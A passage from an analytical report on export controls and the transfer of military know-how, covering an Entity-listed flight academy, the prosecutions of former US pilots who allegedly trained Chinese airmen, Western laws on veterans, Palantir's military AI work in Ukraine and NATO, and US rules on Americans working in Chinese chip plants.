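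If an export office required a license for every flight simulator, it would have to examine thousands of hobbyists to find one Project Elgar. It would also gain little, because programmers elsewhere can write the basic program. Controls make more sense for accurate military data, which few people have, and for the veterans who know how to use it.

### What the Entity List did to the academy

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, put the academy on the Entity List on June 12, 2023. Its notice, *Additions of Entities to the Entity List and Removal of Entity* (2023), lists sixteen organizations for one reason, providing "training to Chinese military pilots using Western and NATO sources". They included the academy's branches in Britain and the UAE, several Chinese aviation companies and Frontier Services Group, a security and aviation company that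 Erik Prince used to run, according to VOA. The notice did not explain what each of them did.

To list an organization, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from several departments can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. For the academy, the license requirement covered everything under the EAR, including ordinary computer programs.

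When the office announced the listing, a senior official said it was imperative to keep US "technologies and know-how" from China's military, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023). But the listing does not stop a retired British pilot from teaching in Oudtshoorn or the academy from taking Chinese money. The academy immediately responded that it did not rely on US exports and that its daily work would not change, according to AFM.aero's *South African Flight School Makes Statement Regarding US Government Action* (2023).

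| Date | What the Commerce Department did | What the academy did, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Listed the academy and 15 others | Hosted Chinese visitors at about this time |
| July–October 2023 | | Set up a company in Hong Kong; bought American simulator software three more times |
| April 2024 | | Received the finished software |
| July 2024 | Listed the Hong Kong company and three others on July 3 | Bought the software again on July 7 |
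| September 2024 | | Shipped the containers |
| March 2025 | Listed ten more organizations | |

The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List* (2024) names the Hong Kong company as Global Training Solutions. Commerce took almost a year to list it, and setting up another company takes little time. That month officials also listed Livingston Aerospace, a British firm whose director, a former Royal Air Force pilot, was also a program manager at the academy, according to the Justice Department.

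The ten entities added in March 2025 were in China, South Africa and the UAE, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said they all had links to the academy. Rossouw called the listing of the three South African firms "essentially irrelevant". He said one had been dormant for at least five years, another offered scenic flights and team-building days, and the third ran psychological tests for airlines choosing students. If he is right, Commerce had started listing companies that had little to do with teaching Chinese pilots, although psychological tests can be part of pilot selection.

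But the listing did hurt the academy in at least one deal. In August 2023 it tried to buy a training aircraft with partial financing from another South African company. After Commerce had listed both the academy and Livingston, that company withdrew, citing US law. A Livingston representative passed on the news, cursing, and asked for suggestions. The financier was neither American nor on the list, so fear of trouble with Washington deterred a company that the legal restriction did not cover.

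The listing also made a $9.95 purchase an export violation, which gave the government one of its grounds for seizing the containers. This may be the listing's most useful effect on Project Elgar, since it did not stop the work. It had this effect only because the academy put its simulators on a ship that stopped at Singapore. If the academy had sent the files over the internet and let the customer buy its own desks and computers, there would have been no containers to seize.

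## Former Western pilots in China: prosecutions and new laws

Flight instructors are harder to detect than shipments of simulators because a retired pilot can teach in China for years without carrying anything a customs officer would recognize. American prosecutors have charged two former US military pilots, Daniel Duggan and Gerald Brown, with training Chinese military pilots. Neither man appears to have gone on trial yet. Several other Western governments had no clear law against such work when the recruitment became public in 2022, and most have since tightened their rules.

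### Duggan's alleged carrier lessons

Duggan left the US Marine Corps, moved to Australia in 2002 and worked for Top Gun Tasmania, a company that sold pleasure flights. He became an Australian citizen, and in 2013 he moved to China. The charges concern his earlier work as an instructor for the Test Flying Academy. Prosecutors allege that between November 2009 and November 2012 he trained Chinese military pilots in South Africa, including in aircraft carrier takeoffs and landings.

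Duggan faces one count of conspiring to violate the Arms Export Control Act, two of violating it and one of conspiring to launder money. The maximum sentences add up to 65 years, though American judges rarely impose close to the maximum. AP (2026) reported that Duggan denies the allegations, has called them political posturing and says the United States has unfairly singled him out.

US prosecutors charged Daniel Duggan in September 2017, but Australian police arrested him only on October 21, 2022, shortly after he returned from China. He has been in prison since then, fighting extradition. A magistrate found him eligible for extradition in May 2024, and then attorney-general Mark Dreyfus ordered it that December.

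Duggan's lawyers challenged that order by arguing that his alleged conduct had to be a crime in both countries when it happened. The extradition treaty covers conduct that both countries punish with more than a year in prison. The American request relied on Australian offenses that took effect on June 30, 2018, more than five years after the last alleged lesson. On April 16, 2026, Stellios (2026) rejected the argument in *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia*. The judge found no such timing rule in the treaty, and under Australia's extradition law the test is whether the conduct would have been an offense when the request arrived, on December 9, 2022.

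Officials had also advised Dreyfus that some much older Australian secrecy offenses applied, but the government did not rely on them to answer Duggan's argument. The court therefore never decided whether the alleged teaching would have been a crime in Australia in 2012.

On December 4, 2026, officials took Duggan from Long Bay prison to Sydney airport to extradite him to the United States, but a last-minute court action stopped them. AFP's *L’Australie bloque l’extradition d’un ancien Marine vers les États-Unis* (2026) reports that Justice Michael Wigney barred the surrender until 5 p.m. on December 11, when the court will consider the case again. According to one of AFP's sources, Duggan now argues that the extradition is invalid because Australia failed to remove him within the 60 days the law allows. He is back in prison, and no American court has yet heard the evidence against him.

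### Brown's alleged job in Shijiazhuang

Brown, 65, flew the F-4, F-15, F-16 and A-10 during more than 24 years in the US Air Force. He later worked as a contractor, teaching American pilots on simulators for the A-10 and then the F-35 stealth fighter. He never flew the F-35 in the Air Force, but the simulator job gave him access to much the same secrets as its pilots, according to Rempfer (2026), *Retired fighter pilot taught Chinese airmen secret US tactics, feds say*.

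According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services* (2026), Brown began arranging a contract to train Chinese military pilots in August 2023 and went to China that December. Prosecutors say he worked at a large air force training base in Shijiazhuang, where he taught electronic warfare and how to suppress enemy air defenses, and gave briefings on American capabilities. He returned to the United States in early February 2026, apparently to sell a condominium, and the FBI arrested him in Indiana on February 25.

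Little of his side of the case is public. WDRB's *Former US Air Force officer accused of training Chinese military pilots* reported that his lawyer told the court he was neither a flight risk nor a danger to the community. His public defender did not answer Rempfer's request for comment. By late April he was on a $200,000 bond and under house arrest at his sister's home in Minnesota, with GPS and video surveillance. Prosecutors said he faced at least six to eight years in prison. No plea or trial date appears to be public.

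Prosecutors also allege that Brown visited South Korea in May 2024, met US Air Force personnel there and secretly collected documents for Chinese military intelligence. He is charged with providing defense services without a license and conspiring to do so, not with espionage. To convict him, prosecutors do not have to show that any particular lesson was secret.

### The delay before an arrest

| | Duggan | Brown |
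|---|---|---|
| Alleged teaching | November 2009 to November 2012 | December 2023 to early February 2026 |
| Charged | September 2017 | February 2026 |
| Arrested | October 2022 | February 2026 |
| Start of teaching to arrest | Almost 13 years | About 2 years and 2 months |
| End of teaching to arrest | Almost 10 years | A few weeks |

The table is weak evidence that investigators have become faster, because both men were arrested soon after they left China. It took nearly five years to charge Duggan and another five to arrest him, and he lived in China for most of that time. The FBI had contacted a colleague of Brown's by January 2024, about a month after Brown arrived, so American investigators were probably already interested in his employer. They could not arrest anyone in Shijiazhuang, and Brown allegedly kept teaching for two more years.

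The threat of arrest mainly deters people who want to go home. Brown owned property in Indiana, and Duggan has a wife and six children. A veteran with fewer ties could stay in China or retire to a country that does not extradite to the United States. Brown reportedly wrote that he hoped to work about five more years and then retire in China, Thailand or Vietnam.

### How the recruiters work

The same broker, a Chinese businessman named Su Bin, appears in both cases. He pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 to conspiring to hack into American defense contractors' networks and was sentenced to nearly four years in prison. The Commerce Department had put his company, Lode Technology, on the Entity List in 2014. According to AFP, emails to Su drew investigators' attention to the group of former pilots that included Duggan. Prosecutors allege that Su was negotiating Brown's contract in August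 2023. If so, his conviction and the Entity List entry interrupted his business but did not end it.

Brown negotiated with Su through a third person, whom prosecutors call a co-conspirator. One of Brown's contacts hoped Brown would be posted to "my base", or else to the Chinese equivalent of the US Air Force Weapons School, which suggests that the contact already worked at that base. Recruiters who find instructors through other instructors don't need to advertise, and people trust a former colleague more easily than a stranger.

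Brown's employer was Stratos Aviation, a Chinese company that US intelligence has accused of hiring Western pilots for their tactical knowledge. When a private company is the employer, the paperwork doesn't name the Chinese military. When Brown came home, he allegedly told US customs officers that he had consulted for commercial airlines.

In June 2024 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint bulletin that the PLA was using private companies in South Africa and China to hire former fighter pilots from member countries, France, Germany and elsewhere. A column republished by the Baton Rouge Post, citing Daily Mail figures, says that at least 18 British pilots trained Chinese military pilots, with six teaching air combat, six teaching submarine hunting and six training future test pilots. In 2022 British officials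 had put the number of recruits at up to 30.

The column reports pay packages worth $330,000, with luxury apartments and free flights. According to messages in the court filings, Brown's salary was $250,000 a year. Prosecutors say he received more than $18,000 a month, plus benefits such as a holiday in Thailand. At $18,000 a month, he would have earned about $470,000 over 26 months.

Money may not have been Brown's main reason for going. He had lost two aviation jobs, one with the cargo airline UPS and one as an F-35 simulator instructor, and his messages showed his enthusiasm for Chinese jets. He first offered to play the enemy in training flights. "All I care about now is going fast again and pulling g's," he allegedly wrote.

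According to the complaint, Brown answered questions about the US Air Force for three hours on his first day in China and gave the PLA a presentation about himself on the second. A recruit who expects only to teach flying may therefore tell the PLA a good deal before he meets a student. Officers can write down his answers and circulate them, whereas his skill as a pilot reaches only the people he teaches. The Five Eyes bulletin described the aims of this recruitment as improving Chinese air operations and gaining insight into Western "tactics, techniques and procedures".

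### Why Britain could only warn its veterans

British intelligence agencies had watched former military pilots working in China for some time. The work was still legal in October 2022, so the Ministry of Defence could only issue an alert to serving and former personnel and promise to review its confidentiality agreements.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 was the obvious law to use, but it punishes damaging disclosures of official information. To convict a flying instructor, prosecutors would have had to identify protected information that he gave his students and, in most cases, show that disclosing it did harm. He could teach a course on formation flying or air combat entirely from unclassified material. Britain also had no equivalent of the American requirement for a license to provide defense services.

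The National Security Act 2023, in force since December 20 of that year, narrowed the gap. It makes disclosing protected information for a foreign power a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, if the person knows, or should know, that the purpose is prejudicial to Britain's safety or interests. Information includes tactics, techniques and procedures, and the act applies to conduct abroad. Material without a secrecy marking can be protected if it is reasonable to expect the government to restrict access to it. A separate offense of assisting a foreign intelligence service might apply to the kind of questioning that Brown allegedly underwent on his first day.

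Prosecutors still have to prove a link between the training and protected information. A Briton who taught Chinese cadets basic flying skills might therefore commit no offense. The British act also has no permit system, so a veteran offered such work has to ask the Ministry of Defence for advice or judge the risk himself.

### Rules in other countries

Australia went further. Giving military-style training to a foreign government had been an offense there since 2018, under one of the laws behind Duggan's extradition. The Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act, in force since May 2024, added a permit system. Former defense staff need a permit before they work for a foreign military or government body, and other citizens and permanent residents need one before they train a foreign force in military tactics or in the use of controlled weapons technology. Doing either without a permit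 can bring up to 20 years in prison.

France included its own restrictions in a military planning law of August 2023. Personnel who have held especially sensitive or specialized posts must notify the defense minister before they take defense or security work for a foreign state or a foreign-controlled company. The minister can object if they might reveal operational know-how in the job. Breaking the rule can lead to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

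Canada, Germany and New Zealand have relied more on general laws. Canada's secrecy law binds some officials for life, and Parliament strengthened it in 2024 as part of a package against foreign interference. In June 2023, after German media reported that former air force pilots were training Chinese ones, Germany's defense minister, Boris Pistorius, asked his Chinese counterpart to stop this. A long-standing German rule lets the ministry forbid some jobs for up to five years after a soldier leaves, and the government has since worked on tighter rules. New Zealand passed a law against foreign interference in late 2025.

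| Country | Who is covered | For how long | Exempt countries | Known use against instructors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Anyone who discloses protected information for a foreign power | No limit | None by name | No conviction apparent |
| Australia | Former defense staff; other citizens and residents who give military training | Officials can release former staff by job and time since leaving; no limit for others | The other four Five Eyes countries | No prosecution apparent |
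| France | Personnel from designated sensitive posts | Ten years after the post | None by name | No conviction apparent |
| Canada | People bound to secrecy, and anyone who breaks the interference laws | For life, for those bound to secrecy | None by name | Police inquiries; no conviction apparent |
| Germany | Retired career soldiers and others with service benefits | Up to five years after leaving | None by name | A protest to China; no prosecution apparent |
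| New Zealand | Anyone who covertly helps a foreign power against the country's interests | No limit | None by name | No prosecution apparent |

The laws may have had an effect despite the lack of convictions. Britain's act apparently deterred the academy from hiring Britons, and a permit system works mostly by refusing applicants or discouraging people from applying. Convictions may still come, since investigators would normally need years to build a case about lessons in another country. But nobody outside the governments can tell how many veterans turned down a job because of the new laws, or how many took one anyway.

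### Are the laws fair?

Duggan's lawyers complain that Australia is helping to punish conduct that it had not yet outlawed. This is a reasonable objection to the extradition but a weaker one to the charges, because the American law he is accused of breaking dates from 1976. Whether that law applies to him may depend partly on his citizenship. Reuters has reported that he gave up his US citizenship in Beijing in 2016 and that the change was backdated to 2012. Even if the 2012 date is used, most of the alleged conduct took place while he was still a US citizen.

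The newer national laws apply only to future work, so they do not punish past training. But they change the terms for people who left the armed forces before the laws existed, and who might have negotiated differently or left earlier had they known. France's ten-year limit reduces this unfairness, and tactical knowledge loses much of its value in that time. However, a limit that runs from the end of military service can miss the people who matter most. Brown left active duty in 1996 and the Air Force altogether in 2007, so a ten-year limit would have expired in 2017. His most recent knowledge came from the F-35 simulator job he lost in 2023. A better rule would run from the time a person last had access to sensitive equipment or training, including as a contractor.

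Job restrictions also cost veterans money. Flying is the only trade many of them know, and much of the foreign demand is for harmless work such as training airline cadets. The American licensing system burdens honest people more than Australia's, which exempts its closest allies. Quick permit decisions and a clear statement that ordinary airline work needs no permit would help. Governments could also offer veterans more of the work that recruiters offer. Western air forces already pay private companies to fly as the enemy in exercises, the job that Brown first proposed to do in China. That would not help everyone, since few employers would have hired Brown at his age and with his record.

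Duggan's complaint that the United States singled him out has some basis. The indictment describes several former military pilots linked to the academy, and he is the one who has spent more than four years in an Australian prison. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Duggan’s US Extradition Appeal Failed But Albanese Could Save Our Fellow Australian* (2026), which takes his side, argues that the prime minister could still intervene. But much of the difference in treatment probably comes from nationality. Britons who taught at the same school broke no British law at the time, and the ITAR does not apply to them while they teach unclassified skills abroad. Prosecutors also charged Duggan five years before the recruitment of Western pilots became a public scandal, which makes it less likely that they were reacting to politics. The decision to ask for his arrest in August 2022 is harder to assess, because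 relations with China were much worse by then.

### What the students learned

An American prosecutor must prove that the defendant willfully provided the training without a license, but not that a Chinese pilot learned anything from it. This makes cases easier to bring, but it leaves open how much harm the training did, and preventing that harm is the main reason for the laws.

The timing of Duggan's alleged teaching makes its harm difficult to measure. China commissioned its first aircraft carrier, the Liaoning, in September 2012, and its pilots first landed J-15 fighters on it that November, the last month of the alleged teaching. Foreign instruction in carrier flying would have been valuable at that point. But Chinese test pilots had also been practicing on a mock carrier deck on land, with an aircraft derived from a Soviet naval fighter, and they might have succeeded on the same schedule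 without outside help. Nobody has published evidence that shows how much each contributed.

Brown's alleged lessons would leave even less visible evidence, because a pilot who understands how Americans attack air defenses may show it only in a war. John Waters, a retired F-16 pilot, told Rempfer that observers often misread what they see another air force do, and that an instructor who can talk students through the tactics and correct them is "pretty significant". His view is plausible and fits what Collins found in the laser laboratories, but he was judging from the allegations and had no knowledge of the classes.

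Britain's act comes closest to targeting harm, since prosecutors must show that protected information passed to a foreign power, but that requirement makes it hard to use against someone who teaches skills. The American and Australian rules are easier to enforce because they control teaching itself, but they also cover lessons that would have done no damage. If China's recruiters mostly want tacit knowledge, the American and Australian approach fits the problem better, provided that officials approve harmless requests quickly.

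No national law covers every qualified instructor. The colleague who allegedly told Brown to delete his messages, for example, had flown for Ecuador's air force. If the new laws make Britons, Australians and Americans too risky to hire, Stratos and its competitors can recruit more pilots from countries that have no such laws but whose air forces have trained with Western ones.

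## Company engineers and military AI: Palantir in Ukraine and NATO

Western governments try to keep their retired pilots out of China, but they welcome Western software engineers in Kyiv and at NATO's headquarters. An army that buys AI software usually needs the company's engineers to make it work. The engineers connect the software to the army's data, adapt it for the staff, and learn a good deal about how the army operates. Palantir, an American data company, has worked in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 it sold NATO a version of the Maven Smart System, which American headquarters use to sort intelligence and choose targets.

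### What a headquarters has to learn

A brigade may want one screen that shows where the enemy's guns are, but have its drone video on one server, its radar tracks on another, and its infantry reporting by text message. Somebody has to connect each source and repair the connection whenever a unit changes its equipment.

Officers then have to define how the software interprets reports. If a drone crew and a patrol report howitzers 300 meters and ten minutes apart, the software needs a rule for whether to show one gun or two. It also needs a rule for when a damaged gun stops being a target. Autonomous systems have to tell destroyed vehicles from working ones, which Steckler says is still difficult for them.

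Engineers must also adjust the image recognition to local conditions. A model trained on clear pictures of tanks in summer may miss a tank under netting in snow. The enemy will also try to fool the model. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

Learning when to distrust the result is harder. Ukraine's main recognition system detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry gives no rate of false alarms, and staff need both numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the software also raises an alarm for 5 percent of harmless objects:

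| Objects on camera | Real targets | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in a quiet sector | 50 | 35 | About 48 | 42% |
| 1,000 in an enemy assembly area | 500 | 350 | 25 | 93% |

The same alert from the same software deserves much less trust in the quiet sector. Experienced analysts may sense this, but new ones have to learn it. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) warns that operators may become too willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations.

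Company engineers can do most of the connecting and adjusting. They can build the definitions into the software, but only officers can set them. The engineers can also explain the model's known weaknesses, but they rarely find out what the drone crew saw when it arrived. The client's staff have to collect that information, and they remain responsible for the strike.

### Palantir's work in Ukraine

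Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, traveled to Kyiv about three months after the full-scale invasion and told Zelensky he was ready to open an office there and supply the company's software. He was the first leader of a major Western company to meet Zelensky since the invasion, according to a Time story on Readly (2024).

Palantir's small Kyiv office employs a few local specialists, who adapt the company's software to the needs of the front and deal with Ukrainian agencies, according to The Insider's *General AI*. Other employees and executives visit regularly. So at least some of the engineers on site are Ukrainians, who will probably remain in the country if Palantir leaves.

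Their work covers much more than targeting. The Economy Ministry uses Palantir software to decide which land to clear of mines first, and the Education Ministry uses it to plan school shelters. For the armed forces, the company combines satellite, drone and other surveillance data. This data used to be in dozens of separate systems, and commanders could wait hours or days for it.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency uses a Palantir platform called PRISMA to plan long-range drone strikes inside Russia, according to UNITED24 Media's *Inside Ukraine's Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia*, a summary of a May 2026 CNN report. The platform suggests routes based on records of earlier flights, including where Russia shot drones down. An army without such software relies on planners to remember these lessons, and loses some of that knowledge whenever a planner is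 transferred.

It is difficult to say how much Palantir has improved Ukraine's results. Karp used to claim that the company was responsible for "most of the targeting in Ukraine". *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) notes that this claim has had little independent verification. In 2026 Karp told UNITED24 Media (*Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*) that parts of the targeting system came from Palantir but "a large part was built by them", meaning the Ukrainians. His second account is more believable because it gives his own company less credit.

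The Insider reports that Ukraine's air force raised the share of Shaheds it shot down from 83 to 91 percent in six months of 2026, during a broad technological overhaul. The share that got through fell by nearly half. But Ukraine was also forming new platoons of interceptor drones at the time, so the figure cannot show how much any one company's software contributed.

### Ukraine's own software

Bienvenue and colleagues write that in February 2022 Ukraine's military lacked its own means of handling intelligence in real time and accepted help from private companies. By February 2024 at least eighteen American technology companies were supporting Ukraine's war effort or its civilian needs. But Ukraine had something to build on. Work on Delta, a Ukrainian system for sharing battlefield information, began in 2016, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*

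Delta started as a digital map and now also analyzes drone video, passes targets to neighboring units and records drone crews' activity. In August 2025, then defense minister Denys Shmyhal ordered all levels of the armed forces to use it and said it would become the only channel for exchanging data, according to Rozouvan in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*.

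Planning is a newer field for Ukrainian developers. In July 2026 an armed forces research institute presented Marichka, an AI system that helps commanders at brigade headquarters and above analyse data before making decisions, according to hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026). *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) presents it as a challenge to Palantir in the last layer of Ukraine's military software that Palantir still controls. No combat results appear to be public, so Marichka is stronger evidence that Ukraine wants to replace Palantir's software than that it can already do so.

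### NATO buys Maven

NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA) closed a deal with Palantir for NATO's version of Maven on March 25, 2025, just six months after NATO had set out what it needed, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The agency saved time by not holding a competition. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that nine NATO countries were already using Maven. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

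The software was for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from a headquarters in Belgium known as SHAPE. Staff first used it in an exercise in May 2025, about two months after the purchase.

In August, SHAPE sponsored a course in Stavanger, Norway, for more than 100 people, many of them from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which directs the alliance's largest exercises. The course had separate versions for ordinary users and developers. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), published by the center, quotes one of the instructors, an army or air force captain from SHAPE, so NATO had its own teachers within five months of buying the system. Palantir's developers also attended and helped staff write scenarios for the next exercise. NATO's programmers, data engineers and analysts work on the software alongside the company's engineers.

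This looks like training the trainers, but someone who has used a program for a few months can more easily show others how to operate it than explain when its answers are wrong. To teach the latter, NATO would need records of the system's mistakes. Exercises provide only some of these because the organizers invent the enemy.

In March 2026, a year after the purchase, Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander of NATO's Norfolk headquarters, said the software was already in place at SHAPE and at the Brunssum headquarters in the Netherlands, and would reach Norfolk in April or May. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he said (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). NATO has not published any measure of whether its staff now plan faster or make better decisions.

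### Why a rich army also struggles

The US military has had Maven in development since 2017, Palantir is a US company, and the Pentagon has money to spend on both. It plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, and in 2025 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub.

Steckler's report on AI in the US military sorts the remaining barriers into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Buying better software removes only some of them. The Replicator program, for example, promised thousands of autonomous drones and other systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Officials involved told Steckler that a committee from the military services chose the aircraft, and that some of the officers may have lacked the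 technical expertise to do so. For one drone, one office then managed the aircraft and another managed its warhead.

The Pentagon also lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, including some of the people who knew how to buy and test equipment. Companies can supply more engineers, but those engineers cannot replace civil servants who know why earlier contracts failed.

Drones are a hard case, and Steckler accepts that software alone is easier to spread. Maven has spread further than Replicator, but its software is only one part of the operation. With Claude added, Maven reportedly let staff process 5,000 targets a day. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Processing a target is not the same as hitting it, but the gap suggests that the supply of targets no longer limited the campaign. Aircraft, munitions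 and the time to check each strike probably mattered more.

Steckler thinks that a total war against a rival such as China would lower most of the barriers, but not all, since some technical and industrial problems take time to solve regardless of funding. Ukraine's experience largely supports his view. Senior leaders there at first resisted FPV drones, and later fiber-optic ones, because they looked crude. The demands of the front overcame this resistance, but only after Russia had gained an early advantage.

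### Ukraine shares its battlefield data

Since 2026, know-how has also been moving from Ukraine to foreign companies through labeled images. To recognize a gun under netting, a model needs thousands of images in which someone has marked the gun. Ukraine has millions of marked images, and people with combat experience did much of the marking. An experienced drone operator may be unable to explain how he spots a hidden gun, but he can draw a box around it. A model trained on enough of these boxes learns part of his skill at recognition, but none of his judgment about when to attack or withdraw.

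Ukraine opened Brave1 Dataroom in January 2026, initially to help Ukrainian companies build drones that find and intercept other drones. The Dataroom runs on Palantir software, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. By May, more than 100 companies were using it to train over 80 models. The team behind Delta built another platform, Avengers Labs, which holds about five million labelled images of tanks, artillery, infantry, aircraft and other targets.

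Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, offered allies access in March, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs under an agreement signed in Kyiv on August 24. In return, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. One of the first pilot projects uses buried fiber-optic cables as sensors to protect British bases from protesters and spies.

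In September Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, especially for drones that keep working without communications or satellite navigation. Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers. The British companies must work inside a secure system and cannot download the images, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Ukraine excludes applicants that have Russian owners or managers, businesses in Russia or operations in occupied territory, or that are under sanctions.

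These rules protect the photographs better than they protect what a model learns from them. A company that trains a model on the platform could end up with software that recognizes a camouflaged Russian howitzer, even though the company never had a copy of the photographs. Public descriptions of the scheme are less clear about who may use or resell the finished model.

In *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the arrangement still gives Kyiv leverage, because Russian equipment and tactics keep changing and partners will keep needing new data. They acknowledge that battlefield data loses value as wars change, that the United States and Israel have combat data of their own, and that artificial data is improving. Their argument would be weaker after a ceasefire, because the supply of new images would shrink and foreign companies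 would already have models trained on the old ones.

### What stays when the engineers leave

Armies may become dependent on software companies because they don't own the software they use. An army that buys a howitzer can keep firing it after a quarrel with the maker, at least until it runs out of parts. After a quarrel with a software company, it may lose updates, support or access altogether. Bienvenue and colleagues argue that companies such as Palantir keep control of systems central to military decisions, and that their investors' interests may differ from the state's.

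Even the Pentagon has less control than its budget would suggest. Toh and Ayoub question whether it can get enough data from companies to check how their systems perform. They also describe a standoff with Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was using, over whether the company could forbid Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that a supplier's usage policy should not limit lawful military applications.

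Politics adds to the risk for Europeans. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, said that backing Ukraine had become controversial in the United States, while the company's support for Israel was drawing a backlash in Europe (Mukhina, 2026, *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash*). European governments are trying to rely less on American suppliers.

The evidence for learning comes mainly from Ukraine. Karp said that Ukrainians were "excavating things we built, making them much more useful." He has an interest in flattering a customer, but Delta and Avengers Labs show that Ukrainian engineers can build large systems themselves. Those examples are weaker evidence that Palantir taught them how. Work on Delta began six years before Karp's visit, so the Ukrainians may have learned quickly from the company because they already had engineers who understood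 the problem.

If Palantir withdrew, Ukraine would keep Delta, its labelled images, its own programmers and the officers who had decided what the software should show. It would probably have most trouble with long-range strike planning and with the Dataroom, where it uses Palantir's products directly. NATO would lose more, because its staff might not be able to keep running the program they had learned to use for long. Its cleaned-up data and agreed definitions would help with a replacement if NATO could get them out in a usable form.

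A client can reduce this risk before it signs a contract. It can insist on the right to export its data and definitions, assign its own developers to work beside the company's, and keep a record of wrong alerts. It also has to retain its own staff. After Fedorov resigned as defense minister, Karp invited him to join a project. Fedorov decided to stay in Ukraine, but a lesser-known programmer might have taken the job.

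### What needs a license

American law treats an engineer in a foreign headquarters as a provider of defense services in some cases, depending on the software, the user and the kind of help given.

Commercial data software usually falls under the EAR, and companies can export much of it to friendly countries without a license. The US Munitions List, which is part of the ITAR, includes some command-and-control systems that link weapons, along with software written specifically for listed weapons. A commercial program can therefore stay under the EAR while a special module for aiming missiles falls under the ITAR.

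The engineer's work needs its own analysis, because helping foreigners to use a weapon is a defense service even if the laptop runs an ordinary program. In Ukraine the range might look like this:

| Help from an American company | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Planning school shelters with the Education Ministry | Commercial software and civilian advice, so not a defense service |
| Explaining to a defense ministry how databases or machine learning work in general | Usually outside the rules, if the lesson stays at the level that schools teach |
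| Installing ordinary office software at a headquarters | Usually outside, unless the work becomes military training |
| Teaching staff officers to run an operation with planning software | Probably military training, so a license is needed |
| Adapting software to plan drone strikes | Help with using weapons, so a license is needed |

These are judgments about the rules, not rulings by the State Department. Neither Palantir nor its clients have published the licenses for their work. Employing Ukrainians does not avoid the problem, because the American company is a U.S. person. A foreign subsidiary is not a U.S. person, but it still needs approval to receive controlled American technical data.

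The State Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would clarify the middle of the table because its entry on military assistance would cover advice that improves a force's capabilities. The entry has no exemption for ordinary business IT, so a company that set up routine software for a foreign headquarters might have to show that it had not improved the army's capabilities.

Licensing also affects know-how from Ukraine. If an American company trains a model on Ukrainian images and builds it into an attack drone, the model may become part of a weapon on the U.S. Munitions List. The company could then need the U.S. government's permission to send the model back to the Ukrainians who labeled the images.

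## The 2022 US rule on Americans working in Chinese chip plants

Palantir's engineers need licenses for some of their work in Ukraine because they help a foreign army use its weapons. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed a license for some commercial work in China that helps a Chinese company make advanced chips. The rule applies even when no American product is involved, so an American who repairs a Dutch machine in a Shanghai chip plant may need a US license.

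The Commerce Department announced the rule on October 7, 2022, along with much larger restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and it took effect on October 12. The department expected about 1,700 extra license applications a year from the whole package, but only five from the main provision on U.S. persons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The department had also said it would normally refuse these applications, so most people had little reason to apply.

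### What counts as support

The EAR had for years required a license for Americans who helped with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles abroad. In March 2021 Commerce spelled out what such help included, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons*. Section 744.6, which eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* reproduces, now defines "support" as any of these acts, if the person knows what they are for:

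- shipping an item that is outside the EAR from one foreign country to another
- transferring such an item within a country
- facilitating either of these
- performing "any contract, service, or employment" that may assist or benefit the prohibited use

The last of these is so broad that it seems to cover even a bookkeeper at a missile factory. Commerce relied on the same definition in a 2025 statement on AI training.

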